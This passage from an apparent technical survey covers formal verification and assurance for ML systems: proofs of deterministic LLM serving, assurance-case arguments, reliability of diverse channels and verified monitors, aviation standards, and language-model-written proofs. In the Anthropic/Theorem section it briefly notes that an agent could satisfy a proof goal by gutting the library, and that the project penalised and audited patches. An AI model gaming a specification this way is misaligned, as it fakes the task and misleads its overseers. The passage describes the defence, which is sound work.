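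The analyser is unverified and has 17,182 lines of code, more than five times as many as the kernels it checks. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) notes that Verus also uses Z3, so a bug in that solver could affect both proofs.

Below the kernels, the result depends on the Triton compiler and the GPU. *Characterizing Real-World Bugs in Tile Programs for Automated Bug Detection* (Rathnasuriya, Song and colleagues, 2026) identified 301 code-generation bugs in eight programming frameworks, including Triton. Many silently gave wrong results, often only for particular array sizes near the edge of a tile. Such a bug doesn't always break determinism, because both invocations run the same faulty code. But a mistake in the last tile of a batch could break it, since the same request might fall in the last tile in one invocation and an earlier tile in the other.

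Yang and colleagues point out that a driver update can also change the bits that a kernel produces. This doesn't contradict Vosti's theorem, which compares runs with the same W. But an auditor who wants to reproduce last month's logits may need the driver that was in use then.

### How Vosti uses the five checks

| Kind of check | Use in Vosti |
|---|---|
| Architecture contracts | Kernel contracts divide the determinism claim between the engine and the kernels |
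| Bounded model checking | None |
| Unbounded proof | Verus proves the invariants for runs of any length |
| Equivalence checking | The analyser compares two invocations of each kernel |
| Runtime assertions | The server refuses to run a kernel without a verified configuration, and compares tokens before reusing a page |

The configuration check connects the kernel proof to the running program. Many servers try several kernel settings while running and keep the fastest. Vosti accepts only settings that the analyser has covered. If the required setting is missing, Vosti reports an error instead of choosing another.

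Bounded model checking would add no guarantee about the engine that Verus doesn't already provide, but it could have been useful during development. Both cache bugs described above take only two or three requests and a few pages to trigger, so a search over small cases would probably find similar bugs and return the exact sequence of events that leads to each one.

Qin and colleagues also tested seven Llama and Gemma models with up to 31 billion parameters. They made 784 comparisons for each model, and all 5,488 matched bit for bit. These tests are most valuable for the parts that neither proof covers, such as the compiler and the GPU. They can't rule out a fault that appears only on another type of GPU or with an untested array size.

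### Effort and speed

| Part | Lines of code | Lines of specification | Lines of proof | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine and model execution | 14,043 | 876 | 64,952 | 52.9 seconds |
| Triton kernels | 3,028 | 500 | 0 | 17.3 seconds per configuration |

The engine needed about 4.6 lines of proof for each line of code. The kernels needed no handwritten proof because the analyser does that work automatically, spending most of its time on attention. Verus ran on a machine with 64 processor cores, while the analyser used one core.

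A reviewer doesn't have to read all 64,952 lines of proof. Of the 876 lines of engine specification, 168 define determinism and 708 state what the engine assumes about kernels and other outside operations. Those 708 lines deserve careful review because an error in them could invalidate the combined result without causing either proof to fail.

Vosti generates tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes. But it processes prompts more slowly than either vLLM or SGLang, partly because its small tiles suit decode better than prefill. Qin and colleagues also simulated four users, each holding a six-turn conversation that began with a 16,000-token prompt. Vosti finished these sessions 1.14 to 2.20 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes. Decode took more than 90% of Vosti's time, so the workload suited it. SGLang's deterministic modes were still faster, as were the default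 modes of vLLM and SGLang.

For someone running Llama 3.1 8B, SGLang with FA3 may therefore be the better practical choice, because it passed every test and runs faster. But Vosti's guarantee also covers untested cases.

Some of the lost speed comes from determinism in general. LMSYS reported in 2025 that SGLang's deterministic mode took about 34% longer on average than its normal mode. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a server that generates tokens with ordinary fast kernels, recomputes them in a fixed way and discards any that differ. This avoids redesigning every kernel but adds checking work to each request, whereas Vosti does its verification in advance.

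### What determinism does not guarantee

Vosti's proof shows that the same request gets the same answer, but it does not show that the answer is what the model should produce. A server that returned zero for every logit would also satisfy the definition. If the kernels used the wrong attention setting, Vosti would reproduce the error in every run. Determinism would make such a fault easier to investigate, but finding it would require comparing the server's output with that of a trusted implementation.

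The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a request ever finishes. A server that accepted requests and never answered them would count as deterministic. The theorem doesn't protect privacy either, since an attacker might still learn from response times whether someone else had recently sent a similar prompt.

The guarantee also applies only to a fixed setup on one GPU. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version can alter a model's answers. Vosti's proof covers only changes in batch size. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* treats agreement between different ways of splitting a model across GPUs as a separate problem.

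Some newer model designs would also need new proofs. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to selected parts of the network, and in some designs the available capacity depends on the other tokens in the batch. Models such as Gated DeltaNet summarise the text so far in a state that they keep updating, so Vosti's invariant about separate cached tokens doesn't fit them. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) describes kernels designed to keep results consistent for Gated DeltaNet and across several ways of dividing a model between GPUs. Extending Vosti's proof to models like Gated DeltaNet would require an invariant linking each stored state to the exact text that produced it, and a proof that processing text in chunks gives the same bits as processing it one token at a time.

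## Building the assurance argument and judging its strength

Vosti's guarantee depends on two proofs and several unproved assumptions, and anyone deciding whether to rely on the server has to weigh them together. An assurance case helps by linking a claim about a system to its evidence in one structured argument. The evidence can include tests, reviews and physical measurements as well as theorems.

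### Claims, evidence and defeaters

Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, defines its main elements:

- A goal, drawn as a rectangle, is a claim, such as "the accumulator never overflows".
- A strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, explains how smaller claims support a larger one.
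- A solution, drawn as a circle, refers to an item of evidence, such as the output of a proof checker.
- A context fixes the scope of a claim, for example the software version and the type of processor.
- An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported.
- A justification gives the reason for a choice, such as why a certain strategy is acceptable.

A hollow diamond marks a claim that still needs an argument. Arrows connect each claim to its support and may not form a loop, so no claim can support itself, even indirectly.

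A defeater is a reason why the argument might fail. GSN shows it as a challenge to one element or arrow, and a cross marks whatever the challenge defeats. The challenge must point to the part of the argument that is at fault. Suppose an engineer supports the claim "the dot product never overflows" with the bounded check that found no overflow up to 64 terms. The 65,794-term input defeats the arrow from the check to the claim, although the check itself was correct. The engineer must narrow the claim or find stronger evidence.

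Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, make this step explicit. In their method, Assurance 2.0, the person writing the argument first states what the evidence measured and then the useful conclusion that follows from it. A separate "sideclaim" records any condition that the conclusion needs. Here the measured claim is that no overflow occurs up to 64 terms, the useful claim is that none occurs in service, and the sideclaim would have to be that no layer has more than 64 terms. Stating the sideclaim makes it obvious that the argument is inadequate for a real network.

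A GSN diagram doesn't make an argument true, as the standard itself warns. It makes the argument easier for a reviewer to attack.

### A small case for the dot product

In an example assurance case, the top claim is that every 8-bit dot product the server computes equals the exact integer sum. The context is one release of the server on a fixed list of processors. The strategy is to follow each dot product from the model file to the result, using a different kind of check for each subclaim.

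| Subclaim | Kind of check | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| If every component keeps its contract, the server calls each kernel only under that kernel's conditions | Architecture contracts | Proof from a contract checker |
| The loader rejects any model file with a layer of more than 65,793 terms | Bounded model checking | Harness covering files with up to four layers |
| Up to that length, the reference loop returns the exact sum | Unbounded proof | Proof of the two loop invariants |
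| If no activation exceeds 127, the fast version returns the same number as the reference loop | Equivalence checking | Proof by aligning the two loops |
| On older processors, the server uses the reference loop whenever an activation exceeds 127 | Runtime assertion | Check on every call, exercised with an activation of 200 |

The evidence depends on assumptions, and the case assigns each of them to further evidence or marks it open.

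| Assumption | Status |
|---|---|
| The loader treats later layers in the same way as the first four | Open until someone proves an invariant for the loop over layers |
| The release build contains both runtime checks | Supported by giving the release program a 65,794-term layer and an activation of 200 |
| The server recognises older processors correctly | Supported by a start-up test with activations 255, 255 and weights 127, 127 |
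| The formal model of the vector instruction matches the processor | Supported by tests on random and extreme inputs, without a proof |
| The accumulator is a 32-bit integer | Supported by a configuration check at start-up |
| The compiler preserves the meaning of the verified code | Open, apart from tests with known answers |
| The solvers and proof checkers are sound | Open, apart from a second checker for the loop proof |
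| The processor keeps computing correctly after start-up | Open |

The owner has to decide whether the open items are acceptable. The gap in the loader proof would probably take little work to close, but a processor can develop a fault at any time.

A reviewer might then ask whether every weight passes through the loader. Suppose a later release lets users add small sets of extra weights through separate code while the server is running. That defeats the strategy, because some dot products no longer start from a checked model file. All five items of evidence remain valid, but the top claim no longer follows from them.

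### Two rover studies

Cardoso and colleagues gave their simulated Curiosity rover a decision-making program so that it could patrol four points on Mars without instructions from Earth. They chose a tool to suit each part of the system. The model checker AJPF explored the decision-making program. Dafny proved properties of a model of how the rover responds to wind and radiation. Another model checker, FDR4, examined the messages between the software and the wheels, arm and mast. Monitors checked messages while the simulation ran.

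One property proved with AJPF was that whenever the rover sets off for a waypoint, its program eventually records that it has arrived. This doesn't show that the rover has actually arrived, because that also depends on navigation software outside the proof.

The researchers connected two of the methods. The Dafny model classed the environment as "fine" when wind speed and radiation were both below 5, and a monitor checked that the messages in the simulation followed this rule. But the researchers did not use the four sets of results to argue for a claim about the whole mission.

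Bourbouh, Farrell and colleagues, in *Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance*, used the assurance case to join the tools. Their rover explores an indoor grid, visits unusually hot spots, avoids obstacles and recharges when necessary. The team identified 25 hazards. The two most general were the loss of the rover and an inspection that ends before the rover has visited every hot spot. From these 25 hazards they derived 28 requirements, all written in the restricted English of FRET, a NASA tool that translates such sentences into logic. Seven requirements needed statements about every cell or every route, which FRET couldn't express directly, so the team used placeholders.

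The three system-level requirements had different outcomes:

| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| The rover never runs out of battery | Kind 2 proved it from the component contracts in under 20 seconds |
| The rover never hits an obstacle | No system-level proof, because the vision component had no model; Event-B proved that planned routes avoid known obstacles |
| The rover visits every reachable hot spot | Kind 2 proved it for a 3 × 3 grid in minutes and a 4 × 4 grid in hours; larger grids did not finish after several days |

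Bourbouh and colleagues report that Kind 2 timed out on some properties that they proved in Event-B. But their Event-B model covered only the route planner, so the requirement to visit every hot spot remained unproved for larger grids.

AdvoCATE, NASA's tool for building assurance cases, generated an outline of the argument from the hazards, requirements and results, which the team then extended. For the battery requirement, the argument needs four subclaims: the formal requirement matches the English one, the verification tool is trustworthy, the design is the same in every tool, and the result is valid given what it assumes about other components.

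The method did not guarantee that the links between the tools were correct. Where no automatic comparison existed, people read the models and judged whether they described the same design. For example, the Event-B model represents a route as a set of grid cells, whereas the Simulink design outputs a plan for the rover to follow. AdvoCATE can record that someone compared the two, but it can't detect a mistake in the comparison. The team also entered some results by hand, and they describe linking the tools as largely ad hoc.

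Translating the requirements into logic could also change their meaning. One English requirement is that the charging station shall be the next destination "whenever the recharge flag is set to true". The formula applies only when the flag changes from false to true. If the flag stayed true for another step, the formula would allow a different destination, though a reader might reasonably expect the English requirement to forbid that.

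The case was interim because the rover had no complete implementation and was not part of a real mission. Its main advantage over the Curiosity study is that each missing link appears in the argument, where a reviewer can find it.

### When checks fail together

People often assume that several checks must be much stronger than one. As an illustration, suppose five independent checks each miss a particular fault one time in ten. They all miss it with probability 0.1⁵, or once in 100,000. Now suppose there is also a 1% chance that their shared specification is wrong, in which case all five miss the fault:

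0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.01001

The total is about 1%, a thousand times higher than before. A sixth check would reduce it by less than a thousandth of a percentage point, but reviewing the specification until the chance of a mistake falls to 0.5% would halve the total.

Besides a shared specification, possible common causes include a shared solver, as in the two halves of the Vosti proof, and a single author for the code, its specification and its tests.

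Even without common causes, the figure of one in 100,000 would not apply to the dot-product case, because its five checks support different subclaims and don't give five chances to catch the same fault. Every subclaim must be true for the argument to work. If each has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 5%.

Bloomfield and Rushby use different calculations for different kinds of argument. When two subclaims independently address the same concern, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the doubts. For example, 95% confidence from testing and 90% from static analysis leave doubts of 5% and 10%, which multiply to 0.5% and give a combined confidence of 99.5%. But if assessors are only 90% confident that the two methods are different enough, the combined confidence falls to about 89.5%, which is lower than the confidence from either method alone.

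The assumption of independence matters most when the evidence is weak. With 49% confidence in each of two subclaims, multiplying the doubts leaves 26% doubt, or 74% confidence. The true confidence could be from 49%, if both subclaims address exactly the same concerns, to 98%, if they address entirely different ones. If every subclaim is a necessary step, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the confidences instead. Adding the doubts, as in the 5% figure above, is more cautious and doesn't require independence.

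### A channel that may be perfect

Safety engineers face a similar problem when they build two versions of a protection system, called channels, either of which can make the system safe. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain that the channels tend to fail on the same demands because some demands are harder than others. So if each channel fails once in 1,000 demands, engineers can't conclude that both fail together only once in a million.

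Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each channel fails on a tenth of those and on no others. Each channel then fails once in 1,000 demands overall. Even if their failures on hard demands are independent, both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or once in 10,000 demands. This is a hundred times the rate we would get by multiplying the two channels' overall failure rates.

The calculation changes if one channel is simple enough that it may have no faults. Littlewood and Rushby started with the example of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it was free of faults. The backup was hard-wired and much simpler.

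Let p be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand. Let q be the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one possible demand. The system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst, that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does. Knowing that the simple channel has a flaw somewhere doesn't make the complex channel more likely to fail on this particular demand, so the two probabilities multiply:

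probability of system failure ≤ p × q

With p = 10⁻³ and q = 10⁻², the bound is 10⁻⁵ per demand, averaged over the assessors' uncertainty. There is a 99% chance that the simple channel is perfect and the system never fails, and a 1% chance that the system fails as often as once in 1,000 demands.

The result has several conditions:

- Either channel must be able to make the system safe alone, with as little shared equipment as possible.
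- "Perfect" means that the channel never fails in a critical way, even if its written specification is wrong. A correct proof is therefore evidence of perfection, but not the same thing.
- If the final tests or analysis reveal a single fault in the simple channel, the claim of perfection collapses.
- The tests used to estimate p must present demands as often as they occur in real use. Littlewood and Rushby consider this feasible for values down to about 10⁻⁴.

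The multiplication also treats p and q as known. In practice assessors estimate both, and a doubt about the requirements would affect both estimates. Littlewood and Rushby therefore reserve a probability C for causes common to the two channels:

C + (1 − C) × p × q

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, which is also a recommended limit for such claims in British nuclear assessments. The bound then rises to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both channels to 10⁻⁴ would reduce the product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would stay at about 10⁻⁵. The value of q is also uncertain. Littlewood and Rushby chose 10⁻² as a cautious example because nobody had experience estimating such probabilities.

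They extend the argument to a complex component supervised by a simple, formally verified monitor. This is close to the Simplex architecture, with a neural network as the complex component. The rate of undetected failures is at most:

M + f × q

Here f is the component's failure rate, q is the chance that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the rate of failures in anything they share, such as a sensor. Suppose a network gives an unsafe command once in 1,000 hours and q is 10⁻³. The product fq is then one undetected failure in a million hours. If the network and the monitor both rely on a camera that fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, the camera accounts for most of the total.

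A monitor can also cause harm by intervening unnecessarily. In 1997, an Airbus A300 on American Airlines Flight 903 stalled and began to roll violently. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, so it reset part of the electronics even though the roll was real, and the pilots' main displays went blank for a time. The monitor met its specification, so proving that it did would not have prevented the incident.

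### The dispute over numerical confidence

Some safety researchers doubt that anyone should calculate confidence in an assurance case. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 proposed methods and found that they could produce implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss several of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples.

A method that averages confidence across subclaims can report high confidence in an argument even when one subclaim has almost no support. In one example with 20 subclaims, 19 at 95% and one at 5%, the average is 90.5%, even if the weak subclaim is that the brakes work. In another example, confidence that a list of hazards was complete dropped from 99.9% to 0.01%, yet the calculated confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

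Assurance 2.0 still uses probabilities but gives them a smaller role. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, assess a case from four perspectives: its logic, its probabilities, the search for defeaters, and the risks that remain. Assessors calculate probabilities only after accepting the argument as logically sound and dealing with the defeaters. A subclaim with 5% confidence would fail the logical assessment, so it could not go unnoticed in an average. For the list of hazards, their formula multiplies confidence in the list by confidence in the other subclaims. With 90% confidence in the other subclaims, the result is 89.9% if confidence in the list is 99.9%, and 76.5% if it is 85%.

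This reply works well for extreme cases but less well for moderate ones. Assessors might accept a subclaim as true with only 70% confidence. Averaging that figure with 19 others at 95% gives 93.75%, which looks reassuring. Bloomfield and Rushby expect assessors to examine the individual figures and investigate the weak ones, but then the useful information is in those figures, not in the average.

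They also point to bad decisions that followed both verbal and numerical estimates. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, a misunderstanding that a number might have prevented. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather. In a study by Diemert, Shortt and Weber, some practitioners doubted that a nuanced judgement could be "reduced to a number".

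Numbers are probably most useful for comparing options within one case. In the earlier illustration, work on the specification would reduce the risk far more than a sixth check would, though the illustration doesn't establish that any real specification has a 1% chance of being wrong.

### What aviation authorities accept

Aviation has the most developed rules for using formal proof as evidence. DO-178C is the main guidance for aircraft software, and its supplement DO-333 explains how formal methods can meet some of the verification objectives. According to a summary by Collins Aerospace (2019), formal methods may satisfy certification objectives and can replace some testing but not all of it.

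DO-178C expects engineers to trace requirements to the code that implements them. This works for the dot-product loop, but nobody can trace "recognise a runway" to particular weights in a network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace therefore studied how formal methods could help with machine learning. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, their April 2023 report found that these methods can help assess a model's stability, robustness and intended behaviour against key objectives in EASA's machine learning guidance.

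The report's practical example is a neural network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff use its output on the ground, so the example doesn't show that EASA would accept similar evidence for a network that steers an aircraft. The report doesn't recommend a particular tool, and EASA notes that the methods need further development to handle larger models.

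A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International has been preparing a dedicated standard, numbered ED-324 and ARP6983, since 2019 but has not finished it. A draft was ready for public comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). That month, SAE International & EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft and now gives a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting reports on use cases and reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

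American authorities are also still working out what evidence to require. The June 2026 report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. Paul, Prince and colleagues, working for the Federal Aviation Administration, tried an approach called Overarching Properties on a system that helps align an aircraft with a runway. It involves checking whether the intended behaviour is right, whether the implementation matches it, and whether anything extra in the implementation could cause harm.

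Developers can also use the architecture to reduce how much they must prove about the network. Littlewood and Rushby describe aircraft guidelines that suggested a system needing Level A, the most demanding level, could combine a main component developed to Level C with a monitor developed to Level A. A verified monitor could meet the strictest requirements in the same way. The network would still have to meet the lower level, and DO-178C was not written for learned weights.

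## Effort, upkeep and machine-written proofs

Designers often supervise a network with a small verified monitor because the monitor is easier to verify than the network. Any check takes work to set up, resources for each run, and further work to repeat when the system changes. Language models have recently made writing proofs, which is part of the set-up, much less work.

### What each check costs

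The figures in this table come from the projects described in earlier sections.

| Check | Set-up | One run | Repeat after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture contracts | A contract for each component, and agreement on vague requirements | Seconds to minutes for the flight control system, hours for the rover on a 4 × 4 grid | Rerun the tool, and revise any contract that changed |
| Bounded model checking | A harness for each function, which a generator can often write | 69 minutes for 16,748 Rust harnesses, though some single checks never finish | Rerun automatically |
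| Unbounded proof about code | Invariants and lemmas, 4.6 lines of proof per line of code for Vosti's engine | 52.9 seconds for Vosti's engine | Repair the proof steps that the change breaks |
| Unbounded proof about a network | A property and a region of inputs | Often seconds or minutes per region, with no guarantee of an answer | Rerun for every region |
| Equivalence checking | A formal model of each instruction, once per kernel language | Up to 163 seconds for Volta's kernels | Rerun for each new version |
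| Runtime assertions | A condition and a safe response | A cost on every request, such as KVGuard's 3.0% to 7.4% more time per token | Test the response again |

The effort differs between checks because they divide the work differently between people and computers. A network verifier searches automatically, so it mostly takes computing time, and some of that time produces no answer. α,β-CROWN's timeouts alone on the 60,000 robustness problems described earlier would take about 35 days if run one after another, and the owner would have to repeat the search after retraining the network.

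A proof by induction usually takes little computing time, but someone has to find the invariants. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that the proofs for the CompCert compiler are eight times as long as the compiler itself. The operating-system kernel seL4 took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify, according to *Pre-QED* by Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026). Writing contracts also takes skill. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* reports that the number of handwritten contracts levelled off around October 2025, when they covered only a small fraction of the library. That plateau led to the automatic harness generator.

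### Four changes and the evidence that survives them

Suppose a team has a complete set of evidence and then changes one thing.

| Evidence | Retrained weights | New kernel | New compiler version | Changed requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract check of the design | Survives | Survives if the kernel keeps the old contract | Survives | Redo |
| Bounded check or proof of other code | Survives if it covers all weights | Survives | Still true of the source | Survives if its property is unchanged |
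| Proof about the network | Redo | Survives for exact arithmetic | Survives for exact arithmetic | Redo if the network's property changes |
| Equivalence of kernel and reference | Survives | Redo | Redo if it concerns compiled code | Usually survives |
| Runtime assertions | Remeasure limits based on the old network | Recheck conditions and tolerances | Test them in the new build | Derive the limits again |

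The dot-product proofs remain valid after the network is retrained, but the team must recheck any C program that contains the weights as constants. The proof for the new network may also fail. The team can then keep the old network, train another, or, if a safe fallback exists, check the property at run time.

A new kernel requires a new equivalence proof, but the proof about the reference loop still applies. In Vosti, the engine proof stays valid and only the kernel analyser has to run again. Murray's allowance for rounding covers any order of addition, so it still holds if the new kernel adds numbers in a different order. A change from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers would require recalculating the allowance.

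**A new compiler version** doesn't invalidate a proof about source code, but the team loses its evidence that the compiled program behaves like the source. It must repeat the tests with known answers and confirm that the new release build still rejects a 65,794-term layer. A proof about machine code doesn't rely on the compiler being correct, but if the new version produces different instructions, the old proof doesn't cover the new program.

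A changed requirement can leave the top claim unsupported even though every existing result is still true. Suppose the road in the crosswind example narrows from 3 metres on each side of the centre line to 2.8. The proof now requires τ + 3ε + δ ≤ 2.8. The sensor and wind terms already use 1.75, so the network's allowance τ falls from 1.25 to 1.05. The existing network proof establishes only the 1.25 bound, so the verifier must run again, and the network may need retraining. The proofs about kernels and memory are unaffected.

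Automation makes this upkeep manageable. Kani runs on every change to the Rust standard library, and Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes a similar arrangement at the messaging service Signal. If a change breaks an expected invariant, the proof fails. Signal's engineers maintain and extend the proofs as part of their normal work, but the proofs cover only the core of one new component.

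### Proofs written by language models

Kleppmann (December 2025) argued in *Prediction* that language models would change the economics of verification. An invalid proof does little harm, because the proof checker rejects it and the model can try again. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, reports using AI to verify the Move programming language's borrow checker, which checks that programs use references to data safely. The work took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. That is roughly four times faster, although nobody did the work without AI to test the estimate.

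The largest project so far is a collaboration between Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project reused the libraries' fuzz harnesses, short programs that developers had already written to run their code on generated inputs. Lim and colleagues describe the procedure:

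1. A compiler combines the library and a harness into one program for RISC-V, an open processor design. For C and C++ code, it adds checks that turn invalid memory accesses and undefined behaviour into crashes.
2. A tool combines this program with formal models of the processor and of Linux, and generates a theorem stating that the program never crashes.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
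4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library, and the tool generates a new theorem for the patched program.

The theorem requires the program to finish normally on every input smaller than 64 MB, without a memory-safety violation or a failed assertion, whatever responses and memory layout the modelled operating system provides. An agent could satisfy this by rewriting the library to do nothing, so the project penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and audited a log of all patches.

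Claude worked on 239 harnesses. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction, far more than people could write or review. The work uncovered hundreds of bugs, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Some bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach.

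The results apply to single-threaded, self-contained RISC-V programs and depend on the models of the processor and Linux. Raising the input limit would require new proofs, and reducing the computing needed to generate proofs remains an open task. The verified programs also contain the added crash checks, which release builds usually leave out. Extending a result to the version that people run on an ordinary server again requires trusting a compiler. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a first proof covering a complete Linux program for x86 processors, which are common in servers and have instructions that are harder to model than RISC-V's.

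Google DeepMind applied similar methods to a deeper property. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, November 2026) announced that AlphaProof Code agents had verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions, with a Lean proof of over three million lines. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) puts the length at about 6.5 million lines and adds that the proof covers a test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole Signal library.

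Human experts chose the properties. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that the work took four weeks and that people had to review only about 1% of the code base. DeepMind put two old bugs back into a separate copy of the code, and in both cases the agents proved that copy insecure. The properties therefore rule out at least those two bugs.

### How far the savings reach

Some numerical code would fit Anthropic and Theorem's procedure well. An engineer could write a harness that splits its input into activations and weights and passes them to the reference dot product, written in C. The 65,794-term input is about 0.13 MB, far below the limit. Signed overflow is undefined behaviour in C, so the added checks would turn an overflow into a crash, and no valid proof could exist until someone fixed the code.

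The same harness would not expose saturation in the fast version, because clipping a sum is well-defined behaviour and does not cause a crash. To catch the fault, the harness would have to call both versions and assert that their results are equal. A proof that the harness never crashes would then also prove that the two versions are equivalent. Many existing harnesses contain assertions of this kind, for example that decompressing a compressed file restores the original.

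GPU kernels are harder to verify because they run many threads at once, while the formal models in this project cover only a single thread. *LARK* shows that AI agents can prove many simple GPU kernels correct, but only for exact arithmetic.

Machine-written proofs help least with verifying learned weights. Network verifiers already work automatically, and making proofs easier to write does not reduce the number of cases the verifiers must search or provide the missing specifications for perception tasks.

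Serving software would probably benefit most, since much of it is ordinary code for scheduling and memory. Keystone, a project described in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), aims to use AI to build a language-model server with machine-checked guarantees. One concern is that a fault could expose one customer's data to another when both share a GPU. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It predicts that coding agents will make verified infrastructure more affordable but cautions that verification can't eliminate every risk.

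### Specifications take a growing share

Lim and colleagues argue that the main difficulty has moved from proving properties to choosing which properties to prove. They illustrate this with a small invented library that opens a block of data, reads from it and closes it. The reading function limits each request to the total size of the data instead of the amount that remains. With 64 bytes of data, two reads of 40 bytes go 16 bytes past the end. The fuzz harness reads only once, so a proof that the harness never crashes is correct even though the library still has the bug.

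One proposal is to use verification harnesses, which interpret the input as an arbitrary sequence of permitted calls, so that a proof covers every client that follows the library's rules. Such harnesses now exist for 29 of the libraries in the Anthropic and Theorem project. On average, they use 89.3% of each library's functions, compared with 22.1% for the original fuzz harnesses. Nobody has yet proved the new harnesses free of crashes, which is harder because the proof needs an invariant that holds after any sequence of calls, but testing with them has already revealed new bugs.

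A language-model server needs the same care, because a harness that sends only one request can't expose the cache bugs described earlier.

Specifications also have to be short enough for people to review. Lim and colleagues left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS because each has more than 2,000 functions, and nobody could properly review a harness of that size. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), an account of a one-person project by a formal methods specialist, argues more generally that generative AI has reduced the effort needed to produce proofs but not, by itself, the effort needed to trust them.

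Equivalence checking avoids some of this work when the old version of a program is trustworthy. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that takes any Rocq source code and generates the theorem that a correct translation into Lean must satisfy.

### Where to start

A team should usually start with the easiest check that could reveal the fault it is most worried about. If that fault lies in the order of events, the team can check the design before writing code. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes blockchain verification work that began when only a design document existed. The Category Labs team found a flaw in the rules for checking account balances and later proved that the C++ function matched the corrected model.

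For a new numerical kernel, a bounded check with two terms comes first, and an equivalence proof is worth attempting once it passes. For a network that controls something dangerous, the team should first find out whether a safe fallback exists. If one does, a Simplex design makes verifying the network optional, though doing so might still reduce unnecessary interventions.

Fuzzing can test a proof's unproved assumptions with little effort. *Keel* (2026) ran its verified proof checker for the Linux kernel on about 64 million altered certificates in four half-hour sessions. The checker never crashed, which supports the assumption that the compiled program behaves like the verified one. The same sessions found five bugs in an unverified checker, two of which no other method had found.

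A check that takes less effort can replace one that takes more if it establishes the same subclaim. If the loader rejects every layer of more than 65,793 terms, nobody has to prove anything about the programs that create model files. If the server always uses the reference loop on older processors, it needs neither the activation check nor the equivalence proof on those processors, though it will run more slowly. A bounded check can replace a loop invariant only if it reaches the largest size the program accepts.
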